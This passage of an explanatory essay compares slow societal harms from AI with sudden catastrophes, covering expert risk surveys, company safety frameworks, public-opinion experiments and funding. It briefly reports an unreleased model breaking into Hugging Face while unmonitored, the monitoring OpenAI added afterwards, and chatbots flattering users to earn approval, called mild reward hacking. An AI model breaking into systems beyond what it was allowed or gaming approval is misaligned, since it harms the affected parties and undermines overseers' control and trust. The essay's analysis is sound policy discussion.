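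That suggests slow harms may be harder to fix, but Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't show why some estimates fell further than others. They deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have imagined a new tax system and another a few safety tests. Risks with higher starting estimates also had more room to fall.

### Why did no risk fall below 5%?

Even with mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They may be right, particularly about AI-enabled weapons, but it's surprising that they rated none of them lower.

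One reason is that people tend to spread their points across whatever options a survey offers. With five levels, an even split would give catastrophe 20 points. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% but gives three-quarters of the weight to that judgement and a quarter to an even split. Their answer would be (0.75 × 1%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 5.75%.

The average can also hide large disagreements. If nine experts in ten say 1% and the tenth says 45%, the mean is 5.4%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most sharply about how much weight to give catastrophic outcomes. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also be unusually worried about them. In earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did.

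The result for AI welfare is another reason for caution. This category covers harm to AI systems themselves, which the scale had no column for. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a judgement about the risk. AI welfare was still one of the 24 risks that stayed above 5%, which suggests that part of the 5% comes from the survey format.

These percentages should not be combined as though the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. A single war involving AI-designed weapons, for example, might count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study,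 warns against calculating a single overall figure because of this overlap.

### Is $100 billion as bad as a million deaths?

The scale treats a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion as the same level of harm, the lowest that counts as catastrophic. At the British value of £2 million per death, a million deaths would be a loss of £2 trillion. The financial threshold is about £75 billion, equivalent to 37,500 deaths. The threshold for deaths is therefore about 27 times higher than the financial one.

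The threshold was originally $10 billion. In a pilot test with six experts, participants thought this was too low, since some estimates already put the annual cost of cybercrime above it. Raising it left a gap between levels, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any of them. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds aren't equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

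MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied to any of the ten kinds of harm, so every risk had ten chances to reach "catastrophic". Economic harms are probably especially likely to get that rating, because the $100 billion threshold is small for a large economy. One percent of American national income is more than $300 billion a year. A fairly modest shift from wages to profits would therefore qualify if an expert counted the workers' loss and ignored the owners' gain.

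The experts weren't sure whether to subtract such gains. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one who thought a year's unemployment for 200 graphic designers would already be substantial harm, even if everyone else benefited. Another discussed a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants. An analyst could count all the resulting deaths, or only those that wouldn't have happened with the test doctors would otherwise have used. The study didn't settle this, so different experts may have answered different questions.

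Other features of the scale probably make slow harms look less serious. None of the ten columns covers loneliness, life satisfaction or loss of skill. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may find it easier to picture a cyberattack reaching a threshold than a gradual social change doing so. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns without using the scale. Some of them may have worried about harms the scale doesn't measure.

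The mean severity also treats the five levels as evenly spaced, although their death tolls are not. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and catastrophe. The first might kill 50 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to expected deaths than the mean.

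Even that percentage can represent very different amounts of harm, because an expert who rated power centralisation could have been thinking of either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. An 18% chance of a million deaths within five years is 36,000 expected deaths a year, about 11 times the 3,250 in the WELLBY example. An 18% chance of losing $100 billion over the same period is an expected loss of about £2.7 billion a year, less than half the £6.5 billion in that example.

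## How does the comparison change AI safety work?

An AI lab can do most of the work of preventing accidents in its own systems, but it can do much less about slow harms because the damage appears outside the lab and the remedy is often a law or a tax. Companies and governments disagree about which slow harms belong in AI safety, and OpenAI has moved manipulation out of its main safety framework and back into another one. Experiments suggest that warnings about catastrophe don't make the public worry less about present harms, but it is much less clear whether these warnings change where funding goes.

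### Tools for each kind of harm

To prevent accidents, a company can test a system before release, limit the damage it can do if it fails, and investigate when something goes wrong. OpenAI did some of this in 2026, after an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model because the company had underestimated it.

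OpenAI then required monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models by trial and error. The monitor checks a model's internal activity as it produces each word or piece of a word, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing the company needs. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks, partly because its next model, Astra, might have become dangerously good at hacking. It didn't need anyone's permission to take these steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes similar tools, including sealed test environments, alignment tests, monitoring and incident response.

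Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether ChatGPT was making its users lonelier. Testing replies before release wouldn't help much, because no single reply makes anyone lonely. The company could withhold a new feature from a random group of users for a year and then survey everyone, an experiment that would be much harder for outsiders to run. But it wouldn't learn much about how the friends those users had stopped phoning were affected. If the harm were lower wages, the remedy might be a tax or help for workers, which no company can impose on other companies.

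| Tool | Mainly useful against | Can a lab do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Accidents | Yes, though outsiders have reason to check the results |
| Fail-safes, such as sealed test environments | Accidents | Yes, for its own systems |
| Incident investigation | Accidents | Partly: it has the records, but also a reason to play down its mistakes |
| Studies of users over months or years | Slow harms | Partly: it can't easily study people who don't use its product |
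| Long-term monitoring of the population | Slow harms | No |
| Competition and tax policy | Slow harms | No |

Testing before release can miss even ordinary failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Long-term monitoring would therefore help with both physical accidents and slow social harms.

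A lab can also fix some slow harms at the source, for example by training its chatbot to flatter people less. But if users prefer flattery, the lab may lose some of them to a rival that hasn't done this.

### Where companies and governments draw the line

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it tests for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, keeps three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk has to meet five criteria:

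1. **Plausible:** someone can describe how the AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to being able to cause it.
3. **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

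Most slow harms would fail the fifth criterion. A chatbot that flatters people harms them gradually, and the company can retrain it. Gradual disempowerment might pass, because people may be unable to reverse it by the time they feel its effects. But it would probably fail the second criterion, since no test of a single model can show how close society is to losing control of its institutions.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI would no longer assess models before release for their ability to manipulate people, including to swing elections. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead address manipulation through its rules for how models behave, limits on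 political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, accepts that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response. But it argues that no such response could cope with the most extreme level of persuasion in OpenAI's earlier framework, so OpenAI should watch for it long before it arrives. The evidence so far supports each side a little. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in everyday use barely changed people's views, which suggests that the danger isn't urgent. But the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show that a company can measure manipulation in people before it becomes extreme.

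The European Union took the opposite course a few months later with its Code of Practice, which sets out how companies with the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks to society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these include harm to "societal well-being" and to democratic processes. The Code is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but companies that don't follow it still have to obey the law.

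OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk, at least formally. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, covers all four of the Code's risks, including manipulation. For the other three, it describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The framework's definition mostly covers organised campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference, so it would probably exclude a chatbot that flatters its users because they like being flattered.

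Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was again rewriting its own framework, because of the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability. The breach had a date and a victim and prompted a rewrite fairly quickly, but no single event is likely to prompt one over flattery.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This threshold is also high, and it concerns misuse more than the ordinary effects of a chatbot.

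Emotional reliance is becoming a routine safety concern. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users were in distress and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. These tests can show whether a model encourages an unhealthy attachment in a given conversation, but not whether its users have fewer friends a year later.

OpenAI seems to treat harm to young people, but not harm to workers, as a safety matter. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) put youth protection under "Safety", next to the security of its most advanced models. It put jobs, AI literacy and deepfakes under a separate heading, "AI resilience".

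Britain narrowed the official remit of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Yet the institute's researchers later helped run some of the largest studies of slow harms, including the persuasion experiments with almost 77,000 people and the trial of chatbots that try to befriend their users.

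### What AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The researchers then sorted the answers by hand:

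| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Errors and other limits on performance | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

(The table leaves out many smaller or vaguer categories, and some answers count in more than one.)

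Existential risk and alignment together come to at most 7.4%, while the main slow harms in the table, from jobs to disempowerment, come to at most 20%. About as many people worried about ordinary errors, the category closest to accidents, as about alignment. But the largest categories were malicious use and misuse, which can cause either kind of harm. The survey supports the view that most AI researchers don't put extinction first, but is weaker evidence that they put slow harms first.

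The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also doesn't show that researchers think extinction unlikely. In a separate survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%. Someone could give that answer and still name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as forecasters and was run by an organisation focused on existential risk. But their own question asked for only one worry, so the answers don't show what else worried respondents.

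Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI. Karanam was the main person who sorted the answers, and the line between "existential risk" and "alignment and control" is partly a matter of judgement.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. The official response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses analysed came from about 4% of those invited, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to finish. The answers are also more than two years old. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and researchers who dismissed loss of control in 2024 may have changed their minds.

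### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often say that talking about existential risk distracts people from what AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* replies to one of the best-known examples, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

Critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms through effects such as hyping AI and giving technology executives more influence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. It finds the claim about hype weak, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. It gives more weight to the claim about influence, since executives who resist regulation while promising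 to regulate themselves could well distract from present problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three experiments between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about one of three subjects:

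- AI as a threat to humanity's existence
- its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation
- its benefits

A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the other groups read differed in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

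People who read about existential threats rated AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not rate it less capable of causing immediate harms. In the first experiment they rated it 0.18 points more capable of causing these too, though the evidence for this difference was weaker in the third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

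One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. People who read about existential threats thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third, larger experiment, the estimate was 0.11 points higher. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely.

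*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes the study as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. But the study undermines the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about one danger makes people care less about another.

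### Why attention isn't the same as funding

A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of losing their job. But a charity with £10 million to give away has to choose which risks to fund, and a researcher with one year left on her contract has to choose which to study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's study. It says the result counts against the idea that worry about extinction distracts individuals from other harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

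A smaller share of funding isn't necessarily a smaller amount. Suppose funders spend £10 million a year on AI's risks, half of it on present harms. Warnings of catastrophe then bring in new donors, so total spending rises to £16 million, but the share for present harms falls to 35%. Spending on present harms still rises, from £5 million to £5.6 million. Without the new donors, the same change in shares would have cut it to £3.5 million. To find out which has happened, someone would have to trace where the new money came from and what it would otherwise have paid for.

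The available figures don't show whether funding one kind of AI safety research takes money from another. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, using a fairly broad definition. Because that share is so small, safety research of every kind probably competes more with the rest of AI research than with other safety research. The UK AI Security Institute offered £8.5 million in 2024 for research on "systemic" safety, which is about how society copes with AI, and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. These amounts don't show what it would have spent on one if it had ignored the other.

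### Which risks move people to act?

Public concern can still affect policy if people act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

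Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, so the results don't show that slow harms in general move people more than catastrophes do. The mental health theme would have scored about average without one especially unpopular message.

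The messages about children may have succeeded largely because of accidents or similar events. In focus groups, people kept mentioning two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Americans hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when one of those deaths was in the news. Slow harms seem to get much more attention once people know of a specific victim.

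This method forces people to rank messages, so it can't show whether anyone would sign a petition. The focus groups suggested that many wouldn't. People cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political question. The researchers also work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and were looking for effective messages.

Some campaigners hope that everyday worries about AI will create demand for rules that reduce its risks in general, including the worst ones. That could happen, but a law inspired by worries about jobs or children might do nothing to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Anyone who campaigns on one harm to prevent another needs to check what the resulting law covers.

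### What belongs in AI safety?

Kasirzadeh wants researchers and governments to take the gradual path to catastrophe as seriously as the sudden one. Some other experts also think the gradual path is neglected. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". In a 2025 review, Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár found that much published safety research already deals with practical problems in current systems. They worried that defining the field by extinction risk would put off researchers who work on those problems.

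Others would put loss of control first because nobody could undo it. A government that taxes AI companies too lightly can raise the tax next year, but people who have lost control of AI may never get another chance. This is a strong reason to prevent permanent harms before temporary ones, but a weaker reason to prevent sudden harms before slow ones, since Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to be permanent too. The case for putting sudden loss of control first depends more on timing. If Christiano is right that there is a high risk of it within three years, work to prevent it can't wait, but work on a decline that takes decades perhaps can.

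Some people also fear that a wider definition would dilute safety research. OpenAI gives a similar reason for setting its threshold as high as thousands of deaths, which is that the most severe risks should get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have used the deliberately clumsy term "AI notkilleveryoneism", partly because people were using "AI safety" for so many other things. They worry that if "safety" includes everything from rude answers to extinction, a company can spend its whole safety budget on rude answers and still say that it takes safety seriously.

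A narrow definition of safety allows the opposite evasion, because a company could truthfully announce that its model had passed every safety test even if the model was making millions of people slightly lonelier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are partly objecting to this when they complain that researchers treat bias and concentrated power as marginal. Companies could avoid both problems by publishing separate budgets and test results for each kind of harm. It would then matter less which harms they called "safety".

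Priorities also depend on who can do the work. A researcher who detects deception in language models and an economist who designs taxes on profits may be of little use in each other's jobs. Plenty of economists, competition lawyers and public health researchers already study slow harms from other causes. So someone who thinks slow harms matter more could still reasonably want most technical safety researchers to keep working on loss of control, and more economists to study AI.

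### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment should be only one of many defences, and that resilience is the most neglected. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. That would give institutions time to adapt, if governments reform them.

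*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, people wrote better software, patched it faster and paid hackers to report flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

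They prefer building resilience to limiting who can have powerful models, because limits have a single point of failure. If rivals can match the best models within months, or a breakthrough makes such models cheap to train, the limits stop working and society is unprepared. They accept that governments have been slow to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

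Most of their examples are sudden attacks, so the idea is harder to apply to slow harms. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) offers a more general scheme, in which society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. In the case of the thieves who copy a grandson's voice, a government could avoid some calls by making companies check who is cloning a voice. A family could defend itself by agreeing on a password, and a bank could remedy the loss with a refund.

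Remedies are much harder when nobody can identify the victims. A bank can refund stolen money, but there is no equivalent remedy for a friendship that faded because a chatbot was easier company. Resilience also offers little protection against the kind of permanent takeover that Christiano fears.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. But schools, hospitals and taxpayers could then end up paying to protect themselves from products that make other people rich. A tax on AI companies could fund the same defences without that drawback, though it would make the idea harder for the companies to accept.

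### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures would reduce both kinds of harm, so people can support them without agreeing on which kind matters more.

A chatbot that flatters users to get a thumbs up is showing a mild form of the reward hacking that worries Christiano. Flattery is common and fairly easy to measure, so researchers can use it to test methods for training models on what people want rather than on what earns approval. They may later need these methods for more dangerous behaviour, though a method that works on flattery might still fail on a model that is deliberately hiding what it does.

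If doctors regularly did colonoscopies without AI, they would be less likely to lose the skill, and the clinic could keep working if the software failed. The same applies to power grid operators. However, patients examined on practice days may get slightly worse care.

Independent researchers with access to an AI company's records could look for signs both that a model was evading control and that its users were becoming dependent on it. Their access would need strong privacy rules, because many of those records are intimate conversations.

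When the same rules bind every AI company, no company loses customers to a rival by spending longer on testing or making its chatbot less flattering.

Other measures help with one kind of harm and make the other worse. A government could reduce the risk of a disaster by licensing only a few companies to build the most powerful models, since it would have fewer companies to inspect. But those companies would face less competition and could end up with even more of the profits and political influence. Breaking up a dominant AI company could spread the gains more widely, but it could also add competitors to a race that the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues already rated among AI's most severe risks.
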